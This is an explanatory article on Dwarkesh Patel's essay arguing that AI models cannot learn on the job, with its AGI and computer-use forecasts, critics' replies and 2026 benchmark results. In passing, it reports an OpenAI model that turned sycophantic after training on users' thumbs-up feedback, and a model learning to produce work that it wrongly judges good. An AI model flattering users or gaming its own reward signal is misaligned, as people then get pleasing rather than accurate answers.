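# Dwarkesh Patel's "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner"

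## The argument that AI models cannot learn on the job

Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster in the San Francisco Bay Area who does long interviews with AI researchers, company heads and academics. In September 2024, when he was 23, TIME magazine named him one of the hundred most influential people in AI. Tharin Pillay wrote in TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024) that his show had become vital listening for people who work on AI. Patel published *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* on 2 June 2025 on Substack, which hosts his podcast. A 14-minute audio version followed on 3 July, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast archive.

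AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, though writers draw the line in different places. Patel argued that AI models lack continual learning, the ability to keep gaining lasting skills and knowledge from experience after release without losing what they already had, and that this would delay the automation of most office work by years. In November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects superintelligence, meaning AI better than the best human experts in essentially every field, by 2030. He still holds that models lack continual learning. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published eleven days later, he said that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot work as his video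 editor.

### What a model keeps and what it loses

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models at the AI company Anthropic, described the process in a May 2025 episode of Patel's podcast, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, and training rewards it for the probability it gave to the token that came next. Every token in the text therefore yields a small correction.

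Developers can then change the weights in other ways. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error, in which actions that earn reward become more likely. Its signal is usually much sparser. A model may take hundreds of steps to write a program, and the only feedback is whether the program passes its tests. According to Anthropic's Sholto Douglas, Bricken's fellow guest, the big advance of the year before the essay was RL on tasks with a clean automatic check, such as mathematics problems and code.

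In ordinary use, a model's weights stay as they were at release, and whatever a user tells the model enters only its context window, the text and other input it can take into account at one time. A model can still improve within a session by drawing on that text, which researchers call in-context learning. Patel's example is drafting an essay. He gives the model an outline and asks for the piece passage by passage. For the first four paragraphs or so, its suggestions are bad. He then rewrites a paragraph from scratch, shows the model his version and tells it bluntly how poor its own was. After that, it can start to offer good suggestions for the next paragraph. The next session begins with the same weights and an empty context window, so the model loses what it had picked up about his taste and its suggestions are bad again.

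Models lack a way to transfer what is in the context window into their weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an online essay on the same problem, likens this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no new ones. The comparison is apt because both stores are large. The weights hold more facts than any person knows, and the window holds hundreds of pages.

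### Five out of ten

Patel disputed a claim he had often heard, that today's AI systems would change the economy more than the internet did even if all AI progress stopped. If the claim were true, it would be odd that large companies have not rebuilt their work around LLMs. People often blame stodgy managers, but Patel thought the managers were being reasonable because, he argued, it is hard to get normal humanlike labour out of these models.

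Patel drew his evidence from his own work. He had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for podcast post-production: rewriting automatic transcripts for readability, finding clips to post on Twitter, and sometimes co-writing essays. These are short, self-contained tasks with language as input and output, the kind of work language models should do best. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at them, which he still called impressive.

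The score is thin evidence about the labour market, since it comes from one user marking his own experiments. It also proves little by itself, because a new human assistant might also be a 5 in the first week. Patel's argument depends on the assistant then getting better while the model stays at the same level, however long he works with it. That is why he could grant that a model may start out better than the average person at many tasks and still prefer to hire the person. He thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small efficiencies as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence.

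Patel illustrated the point by comparing it to teaching the saxophone. A child learns to play by blowing into the instrument, listening to how it sounds and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sends each student away at the first mistake and writes detailed instructions about what went wrong. The next student reads these notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the notes for the one after. No student would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, because each would be playing for the first time. In the analogy, the teacher is the user, each student is a new session of the same model, and the notes are the user's prompt.

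The example works because so much of playing an instrument is tacit, and a teacher's notes can include only what the teacher manages to put into words. How well it applies to office work depends on how much of that work is also tacit. Patel thought a great deal of it was, including editing a podcast.

### Three ways round the problem

The simplest remedy is a longer and better prompt. A user can keep revising the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at the start of each session, but Patel reported that in practice this produces nothing close to the improvement he sees in employees. His saxophone analogy explains part of the failure. He implied that another part is that the user has to know what to write. His editors became very good by noticing for themselves what resonates with the audience and what kind of material excites him, all of which he would have had to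 notice first if they had relied on his instructions.

A second remedy is to let the model write the notes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, compresses a long session into a summary (every 30 minutes or so, by Patel's account) and continues from there. The user can trigger the same step by typing "/compact". Patel expected such summaries to be brittle in fields other than software engineering, because in software most of what matters is already text. But his example of the failure comes from software. He and Claude Code would work out an optimisation with difficulty, and after the compression the model would often reverse it because the summary left out the reason for the change. Douglas had told Patel a few weeks earlier that strong general intelligence plus written memory might be enough, or that the model's weights might need to be changed for each user. He said developers had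 so far explored only written memory.

RL does change the weights, which answers the objection that nothing a model learns lasts. But it requires an environment, which is a set of tasks and a way to score the model's attempts. Patel pointed out that his editors improved without anyone building an environment for each part of their work. He had asked his two guests whether every skill would need its own, which might take the field a decade to work through. Douglas called it a question of efficiency. A lab can pay people to write graded exercises, or it can spend more on computing and let the model keep trying until it happens to succeed. Douglas suspected that an RL loop built for the Dwarkesh Podcast would make models "incredible" at whatever Patel wanted, but customers had no way to set one up.

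Patel also considered whether a model could set up its own training. He would give it high-level feedback, and it would invent practice problems with checkable answers, or build a whole environment for rehearsing the skill it lacked, and train itself on them. To the user, this might feel as natural as teaching a colleague. He thought it sounded "really hard" and did not know how well it would generalise to different tasks and kinds of feedback.

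Douglas had already given him a reason for doubt by pointing out that everyday feedback is hard to interpret. A user's thumbs-up can be a terrible reward signal, he said, citing an OpenAI model that became sycophantic. When Claude gets code nearly right, Douglas sometimes closes the suggestion and copies out the part he wants. A training system that treated the closed suggestion as a rejection would wrongly count a good answer as a bad one.

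This is the weakest part of Patel's case, and critics have also contested his treatment of the other two remedies. He claimed only that the difficulty of the problem means it will take time to solve. He expected models to learn on the job eventually, but he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into models as they are now designed, and so found it hard to believe that it would happen within a few years.

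### If progress stopped

In the essay, Patel disagrees most sharply with Bricken and Douglas. Bricken had said on the podcast that even if AI progress totally stalled, we should expect white-collar work to be automated within five years, because it is so valuable and data on it is so easy to collect. He thought automating it would be worthwhile even if somebody had to spoon-feed the model every task. Douglas agreed, and said he was assuming that current algorithms are sufficient given enough of the right kinds of data, and that the expense is trivial compared with the salaries at stake.

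Their stall, then, was in algorithms, while data collection and training would continue. When Patel pressed for detail, Douglas imagined training a model on "every screen in America" and then using RL on long tasks whose outcome is easy to judge, such as building a website that works, stays up and appeals to people. He conceded that if a lab had only today's internet to train on, the tasks it could usefully set would be very different.

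Patel replied that if progress totally stalled immediately, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Read literally, his condition is stricter than theirs, since a total stall might also rule out new training runs, and to that extent the two sides were discussing different scenarios. But he also addressed their scenario, writing that more data without continual learning would leave white-collar work in a substantially similar position.

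His reason was that a job requires more than the ability to do its tasks. Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model of the time, could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still hired a human to do it because the human would learn his preferences. In an economy full of such cases, AI would automate many tasks but most people would keep their jobs. This coherently explains why a model that can do the work may still not get the job, but it does not lead to a specific number. Patel showed no calculation behind the 25%, which is best read as a rough judgement about how many jobs consist of tasks that a model can do adequately without further learning.

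The 25% estimate is also conditional on AI progress stalling, which did not happen. By Patel's account in November 2026, models could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and a newer one had since solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Employment figures since June 2025 can therefore neither confirm nor refute the estimate, because the models doing the work are far better than those he had in mind. Douglas's bolder forecast has no such condition, so events can test it. He told Patel that an AI able to drop into a white-collar job was very likely within two years and almost certain within five.

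### One model in every job

Patel's view that AI models cannot learn on the job made him cautious about the next few years but "especially bullish" about the next few decades. If the lack of continual learning is what holds the models back, their value should jump once someone solves that problem, and by much more than the value of one good employee.

He had sketched the reason in the May interview. Over a few years he had become a better podcaster and his guests had become better at AI research, but neither had gained the other's skill. Copies of a single model could do both jobs, and if what each copy learned were merged back into the shared model, every copy would have both skills. The same would apply to accounting, law and any other job the model did, so one AI would in effect be learning every job in the world at once. Patel called this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and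 thought such a system might quite rapidly become a superintelligence for practical purposes, without any further algorithmic progress.

This differs from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which is then better at that research. Ordinary deployment drives Patel's intelligence explosion, so none of the copies need to be AI researchers. They don't need to be very good learners either. Douglas remarked that the effect would still occur even if the models were a thousand times less efficient at learning than people, because companies would deploy them so widely.

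Patel assumed that copies of a model could combine what they learn without one job's lessons overwriting another's, but he did not explain how. The rise to superintelligence might also be less rapid if learning from few examples turns out to need a great deal of computing, as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who agreed with much of the essay, noted in a 2025 comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site.

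Patel expected the public to have some warning before AI could learn on the job as a person does. He reasoned that labs have an incentive to release innovations quickly, so people would see a broken early version of continual learning well before the finished ability, rather than a single OpenAI livestream announcing that the problem was solved. Outsiders would get much less warning if a lab kept a learning system for its own research. Patel gave 2032 as his even-odds date for the finished ability, and 2028 for an AI that could do his small business's taxes.

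## The forecasts for computer use and on-the-job learning

Patel gave these dates as even-odds bets, so he thought each ability was as likely to arrive after its date as before it. The 2028 bet is on an AI that can do his small business's taxes end to end, as well as a competent general manager could in a week. It would have to chase receipts on different websites, find whatever is missing, email people back and forth for invoices, fill in the form and send it to the IRS. The 2032 bet is on an AI that can learn "any white-collar work" on the job as quickly, easily and naturally as a person does. For example, after six months as his video editor, it would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would.

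Neither bet specifies a month or a judge. The lack of a judge matters less for the tax bet, because an accountant could check the return. The standard for that bet is also fairly low, since the AI is compared with a general manager, who isn't a tax specialist and may make mistakes. The learning bet would be much harder to settle, because somebody would have to compare an AI's understanding of a company with an employee's after months of work. Read strictly, "any white-collar work" also means that the bet fails if the AI learns more slowly than people in even one office job.

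Patel expected "really cool" demonstrations of computer use in 2026 and 2027, but said they would not amount to handling a week-long project, so they would not count as evidence against his forecast.

### What Douglas and Bricken predicted

Computer use means an AI operating ordinary software and websites through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Patel reports that Douglas and Bricken expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026, and he bet against it. A user would say "Go do my taxes", and the AI would search email, Amazon orders and Slack messages, request missing invoices, decide which purchases were business expenses, ask about the doubtful ones and submit Form 1040, the US individual tax return.

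The two men's forecasts in the episode, which Patel released on 22 May 2025, were more hedged. Douglas answered "totally" when asked whether a model could apply a series of edits in Photoshop by May 2026, and again when asked about booking flights. He did not think it could do Patel's taxes by then "with a high degree of trust". For the end of 2026, he said "absolutely" to filling out receipts for company expense reports. For the whole tax job, he said "if someone cares about it", meaning if a lab did some reinforcement learning on how to interpret the tax code.

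Patel objected that an earlier version of that answer was not a real prediction. He had a point, because if the taxes didn't get done, Douglas could blame the labs' priorities. But Douglas had a reason for the condition. He saw no fundamental difference between computer use and software engineering, except that computer use is slightly harder to turn into a training loop with clear feedback. Labs had put their scarce staff on coding because it was more valuable and easier to make progress on, and he thought one person-month would be enough for a job like searching a user's email for tax records. Patel suspected that the field was further behind. He compared it to language modelling in 2007, when Google researchers had already trained a simple model on two trillion tokens but the techniques that made such models useful were years away.

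### Late feedback, little data and slow research

In the essay, Patel gave three reasons for his doubt. Zvi Mowshowitz answered each of them in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a post on his Substack newsletter.

One reason was the length of the tasks. In reinforcement learning, a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. If the task takes two hours of clicking and typing, the AI has to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and the training run gets one reward for all that computing. Processing images and video adds to the computing each attempt requires. Mowshowitz replied that a job like taxes breaks down into small steps that a trainer can check separately, such as whether the model found the receipt or put the number in the right box. He noted that people also rarely work for hours without some way of checking themselves. He thought a model that could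 click buttons and navigate menus very reliably would have most of what computer use requires.

Patel also pointed to a shortage of data. Language models learned from an enormous stock of text already on the internet, but no comparable stock of recordings of people using computers exists. He cited a comparison from Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour, that training GPT-4 on all the text data available in 1980 would have failed however much computing power the lab had. Patel conceded that text might already teach a model a lot about how interfaces work, or that models might build millions of toy interfaces to practise on. Mowshowitz called the problem highly solvable but declined to say how he would solve it, so this is the least developed of his replies.

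Patel's remaining reason was that even simple ideas take a long time to get working. OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering, came two years after GPT-4 by his count (18 months, if one counts to the preview version). Yet the idea behind it seems simple. As the Chinese lab DeepSeek later described it for its own R1 model, the idea was to train the model to solve math and coding problems whose answers can be checked. Computer use looked much harder to Patel. Mowshowitz argued that the two years included having the idea and committing to it, and that going from an idea known to work to a full implementation took about four months. The four-month figure applies to computer use only if labs already know what works there. Douglas thought they did, and Patel's comparison with 2007 suggests he thought they might not.

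Patel reached his date for computer use by analogy with language models. He put computer use in 2025 at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write passable paragraphs but had little practical use, and he thought that preparing a small business's taxes would take the equivalent of GPT-4. Language models took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected the lack of data and sparse rewards to slow progress in computer use, and better starting models, more computing power and more researchers to speed it up. He guessed that these effects might cancel out. Four years from June 2025 is the middle of 2029, slightly later than the date he chose. Mowshowitz, reading each date as the end of the year, was inclined to take the other side of both bets, though he wanted the terms of the 2032 bet specified in more detail first.

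### Why a checkable task can still be hard to train on

A year later, Patel thought progress on computer use had been oddly slow. It is easy to verify whether an order went through or a tax return was submitted, and models had improved quickly on other verifiable tasks. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published in June 2026, he argued that for models to improve quickly at a task, it also has to be "grindable", meaning that a lab can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can be reset.

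Models learn so little from each attempt at a task that they need to repeat it many times. This is possible with coding because a lab can take a software project with a missing feature, make a thousand identical copies, and set an agent to work on each. But it can't send a thousand agents through the checkout on Amazon's live site, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

This argument is better than the one about long rollouts because Mowshowitz's reply doesn't answer it. Splitting a purchase into ten short steps makes each step easy to check, but the lab still needs a shop that will tolerate thousands of failed purchases. The argument also shows a real difference between computer use and software engineering that Douglas had played down.

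But Patel himself said that labs can get around it by building clones of Gmail, Slack and other common applications and training models on those. In June 2026 this still took a lot of human labour. He expected much faster progress once AI could write faithful clones, and thought that computer use "may soon be solved". Most of the tax job looks suitable for this kind of training. A lab could fill a cloned inbox with invented receipts and have another model play a supplier who is slow to send an invoice.

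The same remedy helps much less with the 2032 bet. Patel's examples of skills that nobody can practise in a simulator include building a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. Each attempt may take months or years, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times to find out which decision mattered. He argued that a model has to learn such work from scarce experience, as people do. He nevertheless sketched an early form of this learning that might exist by the end of 2027. An AI works alongside a user for a week, the user gives it a thumbs up, and further training moves what it learned that week into the base model's weights. This could arrive five years before his even-odds date and still not win the bet, which requires an AI to learn as quickly and easily as a person.

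### Computer use at the end of 2026

Models have passed the human baseline on short computer tasks. *OSWorld* is a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop and web applications. When it appeared in 2024, people completed 72.36% and the best model completed 12.24%. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results for the current version, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best agent system at 90.2% in August 2026.

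Such scores are imprecise. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five computer-use benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of those verdicts wrong, mostly because the scoring program had rejected a valid solution. Some of the remaining gap to 100% is therefore due to benchmark errors. However, *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded agents on more than 2,800 intermediate goals as well as the end result, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

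The tax bet concerns much longer work. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *OSWorld2.0*, a harder benchmark, to test longer tasks. It has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent passes, while full completion counts only the tasks in which it passes all of them. The table gives results from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* and two from a leaderboard kept by Steel.dev. Developers reported most of these scores themselves, under differing conditions, so small gaps between them mean little.

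| System | Partial score | Full completion | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Modified tasks and grading | Steel.dev |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | $15.70 per task | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | Tasks that work offline | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | – | Tasks that work offline | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | – | Tasks that work offline | OpenAI |

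Full completion is the measure that matters to someone who wants to hand over a job. Claude Fable 5.1 earned about 62% of the marks on average in the tasks it did not finish, but a tax return with that many errors is not much use. Simular's agent is cheap per attempt, at $15.70 for work that would take a person more than an hour and a half. At its success rate, that comes to about $56 per finished task, before the cost of finding out which attempts failed.

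The way agents fail also bears on Mowshowitz's reply about short steps. In *OSWorld2.0*, they lost track of constraints, missed information that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checking their work, but they rarely had trouble with basic control of the interface. Qian likewise found that planning and verification caused more of the genuine failures than faulty clicks did. Models have largely learned to click reliably, which Mowshowitz expected to take them most of the way, and the remaining skills are harder to divide into steps with quick feedback. These failures would also spoil a tax return, for example if an agent guessed whether a hotel stay was for business instead of asking.

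OpenAI said in its September announcement that GPT-6 Astra is better at asking focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. The company says the model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar, and its consumer demonstrations include apartment hunting and booking an appointment at the DMV, the state office for driving licences. OpenAI also showed the model filling in a Form 1040. Patel had expected this sort of demonstration, which covers the end of the job, after somebody has found the receipts and settled the doubtful expenses. Fortune (2026) described another of the company's computer-use demonstrations as seamless, "albeit staged".

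As of early December, the forecast of reliable computer use by the end of 2026, as Patel worded it, has not come true. A system that fully completes fewer than half of a set of two-hour tasks can't reliably do a longer one unsupervised. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a startup's essay from July, said that agents were "not there yet" on filing taxes in a government portal. Better models have come out since, but their scores do not overturn that conclusion. Douglas's forecast was more accurate for the narrower tasks he was sure about. Filling out expense reports and booking flights are well within the range of work that current models usually complete, though perhaps not reliably.

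The 2028 bet is different, because scores are rising fast. In July, the best full-completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 was 20.6%, according to Steelman Labs. Claude Fable 5.1 later reached about twice that under its modified conditions. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI's best score rose from 18.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that by November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 had 51.4% on what appears to be the same test. Costs are falling too. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional workflows at less than a third of the cost.

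A working week is about 25 times as long as the median OSWorld 2.0 task, so models still have to improve a lot. But two years remain, and more training of the kind that produced these gains looks able to fix all the listed failures, so a 50% chance by the end of 2028 now looks cautious.

### "This decade or bust"

Patel added a broader forecast to the two bets, writing that AGI timelines are "very lognormal" and that it's "either this decade or bust". He then qualified this, explaining that the chance of AGI arriving in any given year would be lower after 2030.

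Patel's reason was that the computing power used to train the leading models had been growing more than fourfold a year, and he expected limits on chip production, electricity and the share of the world economy that anyone could spend on training to end this growth by about 2030. Five years of fourfold growth multiplies computing power by 4⁵, or 1,024, so if computing did not get cheaper, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $1 trillion. Chips do get cheaper, but not nearly fast enough to make up the difference. Once the growth ended, progress would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and he thought researchers would already have found the easy improvements, at least within deep learning.

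A waiting time is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. The distribution has a long tail, so the event may come fairly soon but may also take decades. An example, with numbers that are not Patel's, has a median of 7 years from 2025 (2032) and a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm of the waiting time. The chance that the event happens within t years is then Φ(ln(t/7)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This gives about 37% within 5 years, 64% within 10 and 85% within 20. The chance rises by an average of about 7 percentage points a year in the first five years, 5 in the next five and 2 in the ten after that.

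Much of that decline occurs because the event has probably already happened. If it hasn't, its chance of happening in the next year is about 11% after 5 years, 10% after 10 and 7% after 20. That chance falls gradually, whereas Patel wrote that the yearly probability "craters". A sharp drop around 2030 has to come from his argument about computing power, and it depends on algorithms not making up for the slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who gave even odds of human-like on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, disagreed on this point because he expected AI to speed up the search for better algorithms.

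If Patel gave on-the-job learning a 50% chance by 2032 and thought progress would slow sharply after 2030, most of that 50% has to come from the years before 2030. The 2032 date therefore makes his forecast sound later than it is. He called misaligned superintelligence in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome", but he also thought the world might look relatively normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

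## Whether the missing ability matters as much as Patel says

Most of Patel's critics accepted that models forget what they pick up in a session, but disputed how much followed from it. Mowshowitz, Kokotajlo and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had shorter timelines than Patel. But Greenblatt's median date for "things going crazy" was also about 2032, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put a lot of probability on longer timelines. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought that existing models were already AGI.

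### How hard Patel had tried

Mowshowitz thought Patel's rating of 5 out of 10 mostly reflected how little work had gone into the tools. Employers invest far more in people, and some new hires lose them money for years. An American doctor needs a degree, four years of medical school and a subsidised residency. If AI progress stalled, Mowshowitz expected companies to start investing in specialised models on a similar scale and to copy whatever worked.

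Mowshowitz also suggested specific fixes. If a model only grasps Patel's style four paragraphs into an essay, Patel could open every session with a curated set of earlier rewrites. If Claude Code keeps undoing an optimisation, a programmer could explain the reason for it in a code comment, where the model would see it before making a change, though Mowshowitz didn't know yet whether this worked. Another option is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which is fine for small changes but won't turn it into a motorcycle repair manual.

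Patel answered by repeating the saxophone analogy in a footnote to his June 2026 essay. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, offers a more useful account of what notes can do. Its author gives each new coding agent a short file of notes and a larger set of documents to search, which works only moderately well. The author suspects that current models are bad at writing and using notes, because a model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not. If so, ordinary training could improve the skill, which would support Mowshowitz's view.

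Patel's later experience is mixed. In February 2026 he rated the models perhaps 7 out of 10 at finding clips, but he still hired people because he couldn't help the models get better. In September, in a sponsor's message accompanying *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he described his team using an agent called Grok Bot, which suggests edits and clips using a file of his preferences. An advertisement is poor evidence of the agent's quality, but the arrangement is close to what Mowshowitz had proposed, and it saves the editors time without replacing them.

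Mowshowitz also thought that today's models would transform the economy even without continual learning, because companies would redesign work around what the models can do. This is compatible with Patel's estimate that less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear, since work can change a great deal while most people stay employed. Their main disagreement is about ordinary jobs. Mowshowitz called Patel a 99th-percentile performer and thought most hours of white-collar work were much less bespoke than Patel's.

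Patel took the opposite view in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He described a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that an AI lab could easily train a model to do it. Patel argued that each biology laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a training pipeline for every small task would cost more than it saved, whereas a human worker faces a hundred such tasks a day and needs no pipeline. The story explains well why the missing ability could matter, but it doesn't show how many jobs are like the biologist's.

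### Differences of degree

Greenblatt agreed that models would not automate most office work without further progress, but he objected to the suggestion that RL is different in kind from human learning. His best guess was that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting, with the brain doing something like an RL update. They may find out how it went from a colleague or by looking at the result, and an AI could learn from the same signals.

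On this account, AI falls short in judging its own work and in sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from each attempt. A model's judgement has to stay accurate even when the model is training to satisfy it, or the model will learn to produce work that it wrongly judges to be good. Greenblatt thought both deficits were matters of degree and were shrinking, though labs publish little that would let outsiders check whether sample efficiency is improving. He thought simple fine-tuning and a bit of RL would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet made this an easy feature to use.

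By June 2026 Patel had moved towards this framing. He called sample efficiency and continual learning "deeply connected problems", because someone learning a single job gets little data and has to make the most of it. But he estimated that models in training are a millionth as sample-efficient as a person, and a difference of degree that large can matter as much as a difference in kind. Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at the AI infrastructure company Baseten, accepted the million-fold gap but said it was "measuring the wrong loop". Optimists argue that a lab pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so the important measure is how quickly the finished model learns within a session.

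Greenblatt also made a point that is harder for Patel to answer. He thought that something other than a lack of on-the-job learning was holding the models back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, they could not match people given three hours for a task, usually because they were poor agents or got confused. Three hours leave little time to learn a job, so Patel's explanation can't account for that failure. It also doesn't account well for the agents that lost track of constraints and skipped checks in *OSWorld2.0*.

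### Whether progress depends on it

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (August 2025), Lambert objected to the goal of making models more like people. He compared the industry to engineers who have stopped trying to build a bird and are turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. He called continual learning an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that researchers find irresistible whether or not they need to solve it. He argued that larger models with more context would end up with something indistinguishable from human learning "for free", and he expected the models of the next 18 months to start making memory features seem magical.

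Patel's December essay doesn't name Lambert, but it contains an answer to his argument. The comparison with people matters because employers pay people tens of trillions of dollars a year for knowledge work, and Patel put the AI labs' revenue four orders of magnitude lower. If models could do the same work, he argued, companies would already be buying far more from the labs. Lambert could reply that AI doesn't have to fill human jobs to be valuable, but he would then have little reason to expect human-like learning to emerge without work aimed at it.

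Buterin accepted that the limit was real but doubted that it would last. He thought it was the sort that holds until somebody finds a "magic trick", as happened when labs applied RL to models' written reasoning. Amodei cited the same precedent in *AI's Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, a Big Technology Podcast interview released on 30 July 2025, after the host read him a passage from Patel's essay. He said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but had turned out to need only RL and room for the model to write things down. He thought there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was also easier than it seemed, but he didn't say what the evidence was.

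Patel replied in December that continual learning would not be solved all at once. He compared it to in-context learning, which appeared in GPT-3 in 2020 and which researchers were still improving five years later. He expected labs to release something called continual learning in 2026, and thought the human-level version might take another five to ten years. He also scaled back his idea of an intelligence explosion driven by deployment, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot, the next thousand would learn less, and competitors would soon copy the method. Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026, according to Transformer. In November 2026 Patel still considered it unsolved.

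Amodei's larger claim was that AI could transform the economy without this ability. He asked Kantrowitz, the host, to imagine a Nobel prize winner in biology who can't absorb any new information. One such person would be frustrating to work with, but ten million of them would still make many breakthroughs. The example is more convincing for research problems that someone can state in full than for the work of Patel's editor, whose value lies in knowing one particular show.

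Patel and Amodei discussed that editor in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei said that an AI that was good at using a computer could watch Patel's earlier interviews, study his past edits, read the audience's comments and question the staff, and then do the job. He pointed to programming, where few customers complained that Claude hadn't spent a year at their company. Patel answered that a codebase is an external memory, and that few other jobs have one. Amodei thought this showed that reading can replace months of learning when the information is available.

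Both points hold, so how much the missing ability matters depends on how much of a job anyone has recorded. Even in programming, the reading adds work. The data company Snorkel AI notes that coding agents explore the whole codebase again in every session, while a person stops needing to after one or two tasks. Amodei guessed, on what he called a 50/50 hunch, that AI would match an editor with six months' experience within one to three years. That would be early 2029 at the latest, about three years before Patel's date.

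### What the labs' training shows

Patel's main argument in the December essay concerns the RL environments that labs were paying for to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is not imminent. People don't rehearse every program they might one day use. He quoted Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, who compared the practice to earlier expert systems, for which companies paid specialists to write their knowledge into software. Millidge saw this as a reason to expect slightly longer AGI timelines.

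Labs may be teaching their models to use Excel without having given up on building one that learns on the job. A lab that expects a human-like learner in three years still has to sell a model this year, and customers want one that can use Excel. Patel considered a related objection, that teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy learn it. He accepted this for browsers and terminals but said that most jobs depend on company-specific skills. That is a good reason to want a model that learns on the job, but it doesn't show that labs have stopped trying to build one.

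Amodei offered a different explanation of the spending. He said GPT-1 generalised poorly because its training text was narrow and literary, whereas GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the internet and began to do tasks it hadn't been specifically taught. For example, it could continue a list of house sizes and prices, which amounted to a crude linear regression. He expected RL to follow the same course, so the purpose of training in many varied environments would be to produce a model that can handle new ones. If so, the training Patel saw as a substitute for learning might give models the ability to learn.

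Patel called this an open empirical question in June 2026. His evidence against it was Amodei's remark that models trained on short contexts may get worse when they serve long ones. Patel took this to mean that skills from short tasks don't fully carry over to long ones, though he admitted he might be reading too much into it. On the other side, Millidge said in the September discussion that RL already generalises in practice and that he thought a lasting gap between test performance and real work was unlikely. The labs' spending fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right.

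Patel also argued that blaming slow adoption is "cope", an excuse for models that can't do the work. Companies hire people all the time, although hiring is risky and new staff take months to settle in. An AI worker could read a company's entire Slack history in minutes, and a company could copy one that had already proved itself. In reply, Amodei cited Claude Code, which is easy to install and equally capable everywhere, yet reaches large enterprises many months after start-ups because of legal review, security checks and budget approval. Slow adoption therefore explains some of the gap. Patel's explanation accounts for more of it, because the delay amounts to months in a business whose revenue was growing tenfold a year, and Amodei agreed that AI had not yet reached AGI.

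### Six months in a context window

If a model could keep six months of work in its context, it might not need to change its weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Amodei told Kantrowitz that nothing in principle prevents a context of 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. He regarded it as an engineering problem.

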